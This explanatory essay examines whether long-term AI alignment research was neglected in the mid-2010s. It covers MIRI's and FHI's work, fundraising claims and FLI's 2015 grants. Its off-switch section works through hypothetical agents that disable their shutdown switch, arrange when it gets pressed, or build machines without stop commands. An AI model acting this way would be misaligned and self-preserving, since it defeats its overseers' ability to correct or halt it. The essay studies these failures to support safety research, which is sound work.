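# The neglect of long-term AI alignment research in the mid-2010s

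## What was said to be neglected?

Long-term AI alignment research is technical work on making smarter-than-human AI pursue the goals its designers intend, done before such AI exists. Smarter-than-human AI, which some writers of the period called "superintelligence", is a hypothetical system that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Between 2014 and 2016, machine learning grew quickly in universities and companies, but only a handful of people worked on alignment full time. Some of them said publicly that the world was neglecting it. In August 2015, two staff members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, went further and said that donors who wanted to fund a lasting technical programme had, in effect, only one place to give.

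### The alignment problem

The first problem is writing down what one wants. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) illustrates this with an example from a standard AI textbook. Designers tell a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible, but the robot can also empty its dirt container. Its best plan is then to dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, over and over. The robot is working correctly, but the designers scored dirt collected when they cared about a clean floor. Mathematical proof does not help much. Engineers who verify a system prove a statement of the form "if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ", and here ψ itself is the mistake. Nobody can prove that ψ captures what people want, because what people want has no formal definition to check it against.

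When a vacuum cleaner is built to maximize a flawed score, someone notices and rewrites the score. The worry about smarter-than-human AI is that this correction might fail. A system that picks whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to stop people from switching it off and to gather resources, since both help with almost any goal. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) was published by the charity evaluator GiveWell, whose Open Philanthropy Project was then studying AI as a possible cause for large donors. It says the risk comes from a system that intensely pursues the precise but flawed goal its programmers gave it, not from misunderstanding. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), MIRI's research agenda, calls a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals.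 It divides the work into building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, specifying goals that are in fact beneficial, and getting the agent to cooperate while its programmers fix their errors.

Near-term machine learning is research that improves the performance or reliability of learning systems usable within a few years. Some of it is ordinary safety work, such as lowering error rates or making a network's decisions easier to inspect. The border with long-term research is blurred. Russell and colleagues sort both kinds under the same four headings (verification, validity, security and control), but with different systems in mind. Under control, for example, the short-term question is how an automated car should return control to its driver, while the long-term question is how to build a system that would not resist being shut down.

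"AI safety" was the wider label, and in sources from the period it covered any work explicitly meant to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI, including forecasting, strategy and policy. For example, a philosopher studying how rival AI projects might cooperate worked on AI safety but not on technical alignment. Much of the disagreement about how many people were in the field arose because some counts included everyone in AI safety and others included only alignment researchers.

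### The setting

The growth was in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Attendance at NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, is a rough measure of its pace. The organisers expected 13,500 people in 2019, over 800% more than in 2012, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2019 Report* (2019). Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014. Two years later, *Artificial intelligence*, a Financial Times profile (Thornhill, 2016), put the salary of a postdoctoral AI specialist in Silicon Valley at about $400,000. By then DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten a champion at the board game Go, which people in 2014 had expected to take another decade.

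Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. He argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and that agents with very different goals would still tend to seek self-preservation and resources. If both claims are true, a very capable system with a carelessly chosen goal could be catastrophic. The book reached the New York Times bestseller list. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review for the journal *Futures*, Brundage (2015) described the earlier literature on long-term AI risk as mostly conference papers, wide-ranging edited volumes and journalistic books. Brundage admired the book but did not think it settled how fast an AI could outstrip everyone else. The economist Robin Hanson had objected that innovation is spread over many places, so no single project could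 race ahead of the rest of the world.

The first large meeting on long-term alignment to include the people building AI took place in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new volunteer-run nonprofit in Boston, hosted it. FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists DeepMind's three founders, Google's director of research Peter Norvig and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell among the members of the organising committee. Long-term alignment was only part of the programme. After a morning of overviews, four long sessions covered the economy, how and when human-level AI might arrive, law and ethics, and the "intelligence explosion", a hypothetical runaway process in which AI systems repeatedly improve their own design. The organisers admitted no press and barred participants from sharing one another's remarks without permission,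 so outsiders cannot check what the industry researchers said there about long-term work.

An open letter followed, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Its signatories called for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and it contains the line "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice by the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, dates the letter to 11 January and counts over 70 first signatories. The total later passed 8,000, including the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Elon Musk, who had attended the conference, gave $10 million for research, which the institute began to distribute as grants that summer.

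A person could have signed the letter with only short-term matters in mind. The first half of Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's paper, which went out with the letter, covers such matters, including unemployment, liability for self-driving cars and privacy. GiveWell's staff said they were unsure how far the signatories meant to endorse research on losing control of advanced AI.

### Who said what

The earliest of these statements, an op-ed by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek (2014), predates both the book and the conference. It ran in The Huffington Post in April 2014 and in The Independent on 1 May. The four, three physicists and a computer scientist, wrote that experts were not doing everything possible to prepare for AI that might be the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity. They said little serious research was going on outside nonprofit institutes such as CSER, FHI, MIRI and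 FLI. The word "small" appears before "non-profit institutes" in the Huffington Post version, which FHI quoted on its website, but not in The Independent's.

The four places named are examples, as "such as" indicates, though readers have often taken them for a complete list of those doing the work. The op-ed also covers research of any kind on the issue, so it concerns AI safety more than technical alignment. Three of its authors were involved with organizations in the field: Tegmark had co-founded FLI, and by 2015 Russell and Tegmark were advisers to MIRI and Hawking was an adviser to CSER.

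On 10 August 2015, Rob Bensinger of MIRI quoted the op-ed in MIRI's *Assessing our past and potential impact* and pointed out that the other three institutes worked on forecasting, strategy, outreach and other global risks, which left MIRI as the one specialising in the technical problem. Bensinger wrote that donors had several opportunities to support technical work at the scale of "funding individual researcher X to work on discrete project Y", and gave as examples Russell and Paul Christiano, who had both received FLI grants. But donors did not have multiple opportunities to back a whole AI group with "a large-scale or long-term program". Bensinger added that MIRI would welcome competitors of that kind, but "they don't yet exist".

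The contrast is between a project and a programme. A project is a discrete piece of work by one researcher or a small group, usually on a grant of one to three years. A programme is a team with its own research agenda and funding meant to keep people on the problem for years, beyond any particular grant. The "or" in Bensinger's phrase "large-scale *or* long-term" matters because MIRI had only three researchers that summer and two more about to start, which is too few to call large-scale. The claim is therefore plausible only as a claim about duration and focus. Read strictly, it is also about what a donor could fund. A team inside Google doing identical work would not have been an opportunity for donors, although the remark that competitors did not exist seems to rule out such a team as well.

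Four days later, on 14 August, MIRI's executive director Nate Soares published *What Sets MIRI Apart?* (2015). Soares wrote that most academics were not yet working on alignment problems and "none are doing it full-time", and that most people in industry were not working on them either. Soares based this on conversations with a number of these people, in a field that "isn't that large". Such conversations are decent evidence for the claims about most people, but weak evidence that no academic worked on alignment full-time, because a single doctoral student with an alignment thesis would disprove it.

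"Full-time" is also an awkward test for academics, because professors teach and sit on committees, and few do any one thing full time. The usual remedy is to count full-time equivalents, where two people working half time count as one. Universities could have supplied several full-time equivalents of alignment work in 2015, and Soares's sentence would still have been literally true.

Both posts were fundraising material. MIRI (2015) had opened a six-week drive in July with targets from $250,000 to $6 million, and its announcement lists the two posts among the pieces staff wrote for it. They answered questions from potential donors, one of whom had asked what MIRI would do that Google would not. Soares closed by telling readers that MIRI was the team to fund if they wanted at least one group doing this kind of research. Soares (2015) later reported in *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser* that the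 drive raised $631,957 from 263 donors. The fundraising does not make the statements false, and MIRI's staff were well placed to know of any rivals. But they were using the lack of rivals to raise money, so the claim needs support from people who were not.

Soares and Fallenstein chose MIRI's topics partly because they were "uncrowded". They left out program verification, which they considered crucial to building reliable systems, mainly because an active community was already studying it. A group that picks its questions this way will find few others working on them, even if neighbouring questions fill up with researchers. So even if MIRI was right that it was nearly alone on its own agenda, that is weak evidence about how neglected alignment was as a whole.

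There is some outside support for the claim of neglect. GiveWell wrote in August 2015 that the field received very little attention from dedicated researchers, and very little of that from people with substantial machine learning expertise. GiveWell had no stake in MIRI's fundraising drive, though one of its analysts, Luke Muehlhauser, had previously run MIRI, and it labelled its review a "shallow overview". Bostrom's *A Difficult Topic* (January 2015) described a "tiny but burgeoning field". In The Register's *Meet the man who inspired Elon Musk’s fear of the robot uprising* (May 2015), he said that people had "almost completely ignored" the problem until recently. Bostrom was a MIRI adviser and ran an institute that also depended on donors, so his statements are better treated as informed opinion than as independent confirmation.

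### Few, too few, and whether more would have helped

"Neglected" can mean that few people worked on a problem, that too few did, or that adding more people would have done some good. Writers of the period switched between these meanings, often within a paragraph. Bensinger noted the absence of competitors, then the chance of a larger impact "in a less crowded space". Soares said that almost nobody did this kind of research, then that it deserved significantly more attention.

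Funders' definitions also mix how much support a problem gets with how much it should get. Open Philanthropy describes neglected causes as those that get less attention from others, and then asks whether they receive little support "relative to their importance", which is a judgement about what they ought to receive. A workable definition has to include some such comparison. Neglectedness is how few people work on a problem and how little money it receives, relative to what it could productively use.

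The advice organisation 80,000 Hours keeps the parts separate. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the good that one extra person does is a product of three terms:

(good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person)

The terms stand for scale, solvability and neglectedness, and the intermediate quantities cancel. One more researcher enlarges a field of five by 20% but a field of 5,000 by only 0.02%. This is the only advantage of a small field, though it can be very large. Because neglectedness is multiplied by the other two terms, the product is zero if extra work in 2015 could not have solved any part of the problem, however few people were working on it.

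GiveWell's staff thought the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away, and that others might do the most important work once the dangers were closer and easier to understand, which would make early efforts redundant. If so, a handful of researchers might have been about the right number. GiveWell still leaned towards preparing early, partly because a mature research field takes years to build. Bostrom argued that recruiting early would put able people in place before the nature of the challenge became clear. He told The Register that three extra people or an extra million dollars could make a difference in this field in a way they could not for world peace. This is an argument that more researchers would have helped, but it doesn't show that there were too few, since the mathematicians recruited might have done more good on something else.

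Counting people and teams can settle only whether few people worked on the problem. Bensinger's claim is the easiest to check this way, because finding one other team that was accepting donations in August 2015 and had its own technical agenda and lasting funding would refute it.

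## Which organisations ran a long-term technical programme?

MIRI's most likely rivals were the other institutes that studied catastrophic risk from AI. In August 2015 GiveWell listed five institutes, including MIRI, but gave financial figures for only two because the others were too new. The table below uses GiveWell's figures and adds the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small American think tank that GiveWell did not list.

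| Institute | Founded | Revenue or budget | Technical alignment work in August 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, Berkeley | 2000 | $1,237,557 in donations (2014) | Main activity; three full-time researchers, two more about to start |
| FHI, Oxford | 2005 | About $1 million budget (2013) | Some papers, alongside philosophy, forecasting and strategy |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), Cambridge | 2012 | No figure | No technical team |
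| FLI, Boston | 2014 | No figure | Grants to outside researchers |
| One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), Stanford | 2014 | No figure | None yet; two of 18 suggested topics |
| GCRI, United States | 2011 | Not in GiveWell's list | No technical team |

The two funding figures are only roughly comparable, because FHI's is a budget of about £700,000 for 2013 and MIRI's is a year of donations. Each covers all of its institute's work, so the figures show that the institutes were of similar size but not how much either spent on technical research.

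The other four had no technical team. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up CSER to study threats of human extinction, including AI. Tallinn also co-founded FLI. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) credits both organisations with a good deal of public outreach in 2014. FLI then became a funder, so a donation to it in 2015 could reach technical researchers through project grants, but Bensinger had already said such grants were available. GCRI's founders, Seth Baum and Tony Barrett, analysed many kinds of catastrophic risk, including nuclear war, and approached AI through risk analysis and policy.

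AI100 had the longest time span of the four. Stanford planned it as a century of research into AI's effects on society, and Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, provided the first funding. Muehlhauser (2015), in *January 2015 Newsletter*, noted that AI100's founding paper lists 18 example topics, two of which amount to the problem of controlling superintelligence. Muehlhauser added that there was no word yet on how soon AI100-funded researchers would study those two.

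### MIRI's turn to research

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and its staff were writing about the alignment problem in depth by 2001. But for several years, before MIRI became a research group, they mainly explained the problem to others by writing for the public, talking to influential thinkers and co-hosting an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. Open Philanthropy gave this history when explaining a 2016 grant to MIRI.

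In its strategy for 2013, MIRI (2013) reported that it had gone from doing three things to doing one. Its rationality training had become a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, and Singularity University had bought the conference. After three months of planning, with input from more than 20 outside advisers, MIRI's leaders decided to put less effort into outreach and concentrate on mathematical research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, explained that October in Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem on its own. He didn't particularly expect that to change, so MIRI would have to do the work. The belief that nobody else was doing this research therefore shaped MIRI's strategy two years before it appeared in a fundraising drive.

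MIRI began 2014 with a list of open problems and one full-time technical researcher. Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares joined that April and Patrick LaVictoire in March 2015, bringing the total to four. It fell to three when Soares gave up research to become executive director. Malo Bourgon (2016), MIRI's chief operating officer, reports that Jessica Taylor joined in August, Andrew Critch in September and Scott Garrabrant in December, so MIRI ended 2015 with six. It also began paying several researchers at other institutions to work part-time on its problems.

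Technical work made up a growing share of MIRI's output over the same period. In 2014 its staff released 14 technical papers and reports, but also 54 interviews with experts, 15 strategic analyses and five papers on strategy. They cut back on interviews halfway through the year. From 2015 most new forecasting and strategy work went to a separate project, AI Impacts. Donors earmarked about $80,000 for it, out of the $1,584,109 that MIRI raised that year.

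If a programme needs guaranteed funding for years ahead, MIRI did not have one either. It spent $1.65 million in 2015, slightly more than its income. Nearly all of its money came from donors who could stop giving at any time, and Peter Thiel, one of the largest, stopped in 2015. Its main grant from FLI ran for three years but paid about $83,000 a year, or 5% of what MIRI spent. The plans that Soares (2015) gave donors for the first three funding targets assumed twelve months of reserves.

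MIRI's staff intended to stay on the problem. Soares told donors that MIRI would not switch topics to win a grant, or when a three-year grant ran out. The record supports this fairly well. Technical research was still at the centre of MIRI's work several years later, and the turn towards policy and public outreach came only with *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024).

### What MIRI worked on

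In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), Soares explained how MIRI chose its topics. He distinguished open problems that researchers know how to solve in principle, but not yet in practice, from those for which they could not write a working program even with a computer the size of Jupiter. MIRI worked on the second kind.

Chess was at first a problem that people did not know how to solve even in principle, and later one they could solve in principle but not in practice. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while no chess move necessarily follows from another. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching the tree of all possible moves and working back from the end. No computer could complete that search, but programmers now knew what they had to approximate, and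 after more than four decades of approximations and shortcuts, Deep Blue beat the world champion.

Soares's example of a problem still at Poe's stage is a machine that fills the universe with as much diamond as possible. The goal is simple, and "diamond" can be defined exactly as carbon atoms each bonded to four others. What is missing becomes clearer in comparison with an easier task, in which an indestructible box displays pictures and questions about them, then scores the answers. A brute-force program for the box treats every possible computer program up to some length as a guess about how the box works. It discards the guesses that contradict what it has observed, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the answers that the remaining guesses predict will score highest. It needs only a predicted score from each guess, so it never has to interpret them.

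The program receives no external score for diamond, so it would have to look inside its own model of the world and count the carbon atoms there. Nobody knew how to write a general modelling method that allows this. The count would also have to keep working when the model changes. Suppose the program starts with a model made of atoms and then learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. Its goal refers to carbon atoms, which are no longer basic objects in the model, so it needs a way to identify them again.

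Soares conceded that this reasoning rests on a controversial assumption, that studying questions of this sort leads to results that make future AI safer whatever its design. He defended it with precedents. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church developed a theory of computation before there were computers to use it on, and Andrey Kolmogorov put probability on firm foundations long after mathematicians had begun running into paradoxes. These cases show that theory can come first and still prove useful. But he cited only successes, and without the failures it is hard to say how often such an effort succeeds.

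In the agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, the diamond problem belongs to the largest of the three parts, reliable agent design. The same part covers how an AI could judge a successor more intelligent than itself. The AI cannot check in advance everything the successor would do, because if it could, the successor would be no smarter. The natural shortcut is to argue that the successor is sound because it reasons in a similar way to the AI, and that way of reasoning is sound. In formal logic, however, a system that accepts this argument about itself becomes inconsistent, a consequence of the incompleteness results of the 1930s.

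Value specification concerns the choice of goal. Soares and Fallenstein proposed that systems learn values from examples, but described how this could fail. If the training examples label happy people as good and suffering people as bad, the simplest rule that fits them may be to value human-shaped things that look happy, and a system that learned this rule might build smiling puppets. They suggested a system that identifies which questions its examples leave open and asks its operators about them.

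### The off switch

*Corrigibility* is MIRI's best-known paper on error tolerance, the part of the agenda about fixing designers' mistakes. Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky wrote it with Stuart Armstrong of FHI, and they presented it in January 2015 at a workshop of AAAI, a leading AI conference. A "corrigible" system cooperates when its makers try to correct it. The paper studies the crudest form of correction, an off switch, because it is simple enough to analyse mathematically.

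A small calculation with invented numbers shows the difficulty. An agent scores 10 for finishing its task and 0 if people switch it off first. It puts the probability that they will press the switch at 0.4. It can also disable the switch, at a cost of 1. Its expected scores are:

- leave the switch alone: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6
- disable the switch: 10 − 1 = 9

An agent that maximises its expected score disables the switch, although nobody programmed it to resist.

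The obvious fix is to reward the agent for being off. If shutdown also scores 10, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 10, while disabling it is still worth 9, so the agent leaves it alone. If shutdown scores less than 7.5, the agent still does better by disabling the switch. If shutdown scores too much, the agent gains by getting itself switched off. For example, if it can press the switch itself, also losing 1 point, pressing it is the best option whenever shutdown scores more than about 11.7.

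The safe range shrinks as the penalty for interfering with the switch gets smaller. If the penalty for disabling or pressing it is only 0.1, the agent's reward for being switched off has to lie between 9.75 and about 10.2. Soares and colleagues proved general versions of both failures. They considered the high reward potentially very dangerous, because an agent that could not reach its own switch might deliberately do harm so that people would press it.

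*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) argues that this danger is less serious than it looks, because such an agent, if given access to its own off switch, would press it and do nothing else. A system that escaped human control would then turn itself off, which would also warn its makers about what it could do. This would be a useful safeguard, but it does not answer the 2015 question of how to get an agent to do its job and also accept correction.

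A fixed payment also goes out of date. If the task becomes worth 20 while the agent is working, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 16 and disabling it is worth 19, so the agent resists again. Armstrong had earlier proposed a method, called utility indifference, that keeps adjusting the payment. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the agent's score after an action *a* is

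- the normal task score, if nobody presses the switch
- the shutdown score plus a correction *f*(*a*), if somebody does

where *f*(*a*) is the task score the agent expects if nobody presses the switch, minus the shutdown score it expects if somebody does. The correction makes the two outcomes equally good on average, whatever the agent has done so far. The authors proved that such an agent will not pay any cost, however small, just to make a press more or less likely.

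This solves the problem in the calculation, but three others remain.

One problem is that the agent has no reason to extend the off switch to anything it builds. Suppose it is writing software to run heavy machinery, and making the machines stop on command would lower its task score from 10 to 9.99. Without the stop command, the agent expects a score of 10 if nobody presses the switch, and the correction raises its score to 10 if somebody does, so it leaves the command out. Making the shutdown score terrible whenever machines keep running does not help, because the correction offsets that too.

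Another problem is that the agent can gain by arranging when the switch gets pressed. In the authors' example, a coin toss gives the agent 10 for heads and nothing for tails, so an agent that just watches expects 5. If it instead builds a small arm that presses the switch whenever the coin lands tails, the switch stays unpressed only after heads. The expected task score given that the switch is not pressed is then 10, and the correction gives the agent 10 after tails as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, which raises its score without making heads any more likely. The authors thought a different way of handling hypothetical outcomes might fix this. They were less hopeful about the machinery problem, because it comes from the same compensation that makes the method work.

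They also assumed that somebody could write down a score for safe shutdown. Such a score is easy enough to imagine for a program that runs on one computer and has had little effect on the outside world, but much harder for a system that has started other processes and built machines.

Soares and colleagues rejected the seemingly simpler approach of adding a penalty for deceiving the programmers or blocking the switch. The agent would still gain from influencing its programmers, and would search for ways to do so that the definition of deception did not cover. They compared the approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

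This work is unlike lowering a test error. A team that wants an image classifier to make fewer mistakes has labelled pictures, a number to reduce and a working program to change. The agent with the off switch correctly calculates that 9 is more than 6. The fault is in what it maximises, so a more accurate agent would only resist more reliably. "Corrigibility" reports no experiments. It sets out five conditions: the agent should shut down on command, not prevent the command, not provoke it, build only things that also obey it, and otherwise do its job. It then proves what particular scoring rules would lead an agent to do, and concludes that no known rule meets all five conditions.

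### Results and a second agenda

Progress was uneven. Bourgon reported that in 2015 MIRI did better than it expected on reasoning about unfinished calculations. A program that cannot complete a computation should still assign reasonable probabilities to the possible answers. If the answer can't be both 3 and 7, the probabilities of 3 and 7 should add up to at most 1. And given enough digits of π, the program should treat 8 and 3 as equally likely among later digits, even without a proof that they are equally common. MIRI found an algorithm for each requirement, but the two algorithms seemed incompatible. In 2016 it developed logical induction, a framework that met both requirements.

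Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar partly answered the question about successors. They gave a computer-checked proof that one can build an endless chain of reasoning systems in which each trusts the next, provided no task can be handed down the chain forever.

Bourgon reported limited progress on error tolerance, less than MIRI had hoped for, and said this might mean that corrigibility was harder to work on than MIRI's researchers had thought. Value specification had been a low priority and saw no big advances. So MIRI's effort in 2015 went mostly into how an idealised agent should reason, and much less into what the agent should want or how people could correct it. Soares and Fallenstein had given a reason for this in their agenda, saying that reliable agent design offered the most questions that researchers could make progress on at the time. But this focus also means that fewer people at MIRI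 worked directly on getting an AI to do what its designers intended than the number of researchers there suggests.

In May 2016 MIRI announced a second agenda, written mainly by Jessica Taylor, on how to make AI systems safe if they descend from the machine learning methods of the day. Bourgon expected it to give more attention to error tolerance and value specification. Later that year MIRI's staff wrote in *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)* that half of the research team had started on it. Open Philanthropy, whose reviewers had been unimpressed by much of the older agenda, said that very little work on the new one existed when it investigated MIRI. MIRI's long-term programme was therefore the mathematical one for nearly all of 2014 to 2016.

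### Technical work at Oxford

FHI belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy and described its subject as "big-picture questions for human civilization", but some of its staff did technical work on alignment. Armstrong did much of it, including his work on utility indifference and his part in the off-switch paper. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) looked for a way to limit the damage a powerful AI could do even with a bad goal. They tried to define what it would mean for an AI to leave the world mostly unchanged. If engineers could build such a definition into a system, they would not have to get its goal exactly right.

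K. Eric Drexler, best known for early work on nanotechnology, took another approach at FHI. His *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015) looked for ways to get safe access to the problem-solving abilities of a superintelligent system. A footnote in MIRI's review of 2014 mentions that FHI had made some technical progress that year.

The two institutes' work overlapped so much that it is easy to count it twice. FHI includes the off-switch paper by Soares and colleagues in its list of publications. MIRI's review of 2015 lists *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a 2016 paper by Armstrong and Laurent Orseau, as MIRI research. Armstrong gives both institutes as his affiliation on the low-impact paper, and MIRI paid him as an outside researcher after the summer of 2015. MIRI's agenda also includes the problem of low impact, and cites a 2012 paper on it by Armstrong and two FHI colleagues, Anders Sandberg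 and Nick Bostrom.

### The claims of August 2015

Bensinger's claim that donors had no second group to fund is mostly right for the institutes. FHI is the only serious counterexample. It accepted donations, and its researchers had kept returning to the same technical questions since at least 2012. But it had no separate technical team with a published agenda like MIRI's, and its budget also paid for ethics, forecasting and strategy. Donors to FHI would have supported some lasting technical research, but they could not have known how much.

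Bensinger's remark that competitors "don't yet exist" is therefore too strong. MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism* (28 August 2015) is more accurate. It calls MIRI the only organisation *specialising* in long-term technical research on alignment, which is compatible with a few people at Oxford doing similar research inside a broader institute. None of the other five institutes specialised in it. Bensinger expected competitors to appear eventually, and the University of California, Berkeley, opened its Center for Human-Compatible AI about a year later. MIRI still had little competition on its own topics. In September 2016 it said that "only a handful" of people were working on the open problems in its technical agenda.

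Soares's claim that no academic worked on alignment full time is harder to check. Armstrong, Levinstein and Drexler worked at a university, so they were academics in the ordinary sense. Their papers show that academics did technical alignment research in 2015, but not that any of them did it full time. Armstrong also worked on strategy, writing with Bostrom and Carl Shulman about what happens when rival teams race to build AI. He is a plausible counterexample to Soares's claim if "alignment" includes strategy, but probably not if it covers only technical research.

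Soares had written a paper with Armstrong and cannot have overlooked him. He may have been thinking only of computer science departments, which would exclude FHI. Even so, a donor who read that no academics did this work full time would have underestimated what Oxford was doing.

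## What work did university researchers do?

FHI was unusual because it was part of a philosophy faculty, where its staff could focus on alignment. Most academics with the right technical training worked in computer science departments, and before 2015 very few of them studied smarter-than-human AI. Better records exist from 2015, when FLI held a grant competition for academics and nonprofits and published what every winner planned to do.

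### Before the competition

In 2008 and 2009, the main professional society for AI researchers, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), held a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures. The society's president, Eric Horvitz, set up the panel and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. Most of the panellists doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen, or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. They still thought it would be useful to have better ways of understanding and verifying what complex software might do. The panel was a study group with no grants to give, so any research depended on individuals taking it up.

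A few university researchers worked on long-term alignment. Marcus Hutter, of the Australian National University, had defined an idealised agent called AIXI, which works much like the brute-force program that Soares described but can deal with any computable environment. No computer could run AIXI, but researchers could use its exact definition to prove theorems about how a very capable agent would behave. Hutter's student Shane Legg discussed the dangers of superintelligence at the end of his 2008 doctoral thesis and later co-founded DeepMind. Two later students of Hutter's, Jan Leike and Tom Everitt, attended a workshop MIRI held in June 2016 on how to specify an AI's preferences. Roman Yampolskiy, of the University of Louisville, wrote about how to confine a dangerous AI so that it could not influence the outside world. Other computer scientists had published on machine ethics and safe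 learning, mostly with existing systems in mind.

### The 2015 competition

In January 2015, FLI called for proposals for about $6 million in grants, funded by Musk's donation. The call, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, offered project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for up to three years, and larger grants for centres that would study AI policy. FLI gave priority to research that would keep AI beneficial even if it far surpassed the systems of the time, but it also accepted work on near-term problems whose solutions were likely to be first steps towards solving long-term ones. An award therefore does not show that the winner was working on long-term alignment.

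About 300 teams applied, asking for about $100 million in total, according to Tegmark's *AI grant results* (2015). A first-round application needed only a 300-to-500-word project summary, a short draft budget and a CV, so the number is better evidence of interest than of commitment, though it does suggest that some researchers had been short of money for this work. Reviewers invited about a quarter of the applicants to submit full proposals. In July FLI chose 37 teams, to which it planned to give about $7 million over three years, according to Tegmark's *And the winners are…* (2015). FLI's later page gives the total as $6.5 million. The money came from Musk, who contributed up to $6 million to this round, and from Open Philanthropy, which added $1,186,000 so that FLI could fund more of the good proposals, as its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes.

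Using the announced total of $7 million:

- share of applicants who won: 37 ÷ 300 ≈ 12%
- share of the requested money that FLI awarded: $7 million ÷ $100 million = 7%
- average request: $100 million ÷ 300 ≈ $333,000
- average award: $7 million ÷ 37 ≈ $189,000, or $63,000 a year over three years

The typical research project received even less than this average, because one award was much larger than the rest. FLI recommended $1.5 million for a joint Oxford and Cambridge policy centre under Bostrom, and $448,807 for four education and conference grants. That left about $5.1 million for the 32 research projects, or $53,000 a year each if they all lasted three years. Open Philanthropy later said it was surprised that many three-year projects had budgets averaging about $60,000 a year, less than it expected one graduate student to cost.

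One reason the budgets were so small is that finalists heard that proposals for under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Open Philanthropy spoke to several applicants who considered withdrawing but stayed in. Some applicants from leading institutions with strong proposals dropped out between the two rounds. Open Philanthropy never had the chance to ask them why, but thought the pressure on budgets might be part of the reason, and might also help explain why the winners included so little deep learning, the fastest-growing part of AI.

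About a decade later, the UK government's AI Security Institute ran a similar competition, though all of it was about alignment, unlike most of FLI's awards. It chose 60 projects from more than 800 proposals, according to Stanford University's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, and the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives the total funding as £27 million. If the number of proposals was close to 800, applications had nearly tripled since FLI's competition, and the success rate had fallen to about 7.5%.

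### Which awards were about smarter-than-human AI

The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* includes a summary of each award. Sorting the summaries by main subject gives a rough breakdown:

| Main subject | Awards |
|---|---|
| Technical work on aligning or controlling highly capable AI | 9 |
| Forecasting, strategy and policy for highly capable AI | 5 |
| Technical work on present or near-term systems | 14 |
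| Law, ethics, economics and weapons policy | 5 |
| Education and meetings | 4 |

Of the 37 awards, 14 addressed smarter-than-human AI, but only nine of those funded technical research. Five went to Stuart Russell, Paul Christiano, Owain Evans, Bas Steunebrink and MIRI's Benya Fallenstein. The other four went to Ramana Kumar at Cambridge, for software to test the kind of reasoning about successors that Fallenstein studied; Seth Herd at Colorado, for simulating an AI with brain-like motivations; Adrian Weller at Cambridge, for AI systems that police one another; and Kaj Sotala, for teaching AI human moral concepts.

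Including some of these nine projects is a judgement call. The summaries of Christiano's, Evans's and Sotala's projects never mention AI that exceeds human ability, although all three deal with how an autonomous system could respect what people want. Leaving them out would reduce the count to six. A broader count might add, for example, Vincent Conitzer's project at Duke on building moral judgement into AI, which its summary connects to "highly-advanced AI systems". On any reasonable count, technical alignment made up less than a third of the awards. Only seven of the nine were academic projects, if Steunebrink's research institute in Switzerland, IDSIA, counts as academic. The other two were MIRI's, which is not a university, and Sotala's, which he carried out through a small nonprofit.

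The 14 technical projects on existing systems covered familiar problems in computer science. Fuxin Li wanted to predict when an image recogniser would be wrong, and Benjamin Rubinstein wanted tools to find out how an attacker could fool a learning system. André Platzer worked on proving that software for cars and aircraft is safe. Outside computer science, Heather Roff studied human control of autonomous weapons, and Michael Wellman studied the risks of automated trading.

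### Learning what people want

Russell's project at Berkeley received $342,727, according to a profile by Revathi Kumar (2016), *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*. It started from inverse reinforcement learning, an older method in which a program watches someone act and infers the goal that best explains their behaviour. Russell's group turned this into a two-player game with a person and a robot. Both succeed to the extent that the person's goal is met, but only the person knows that goal.

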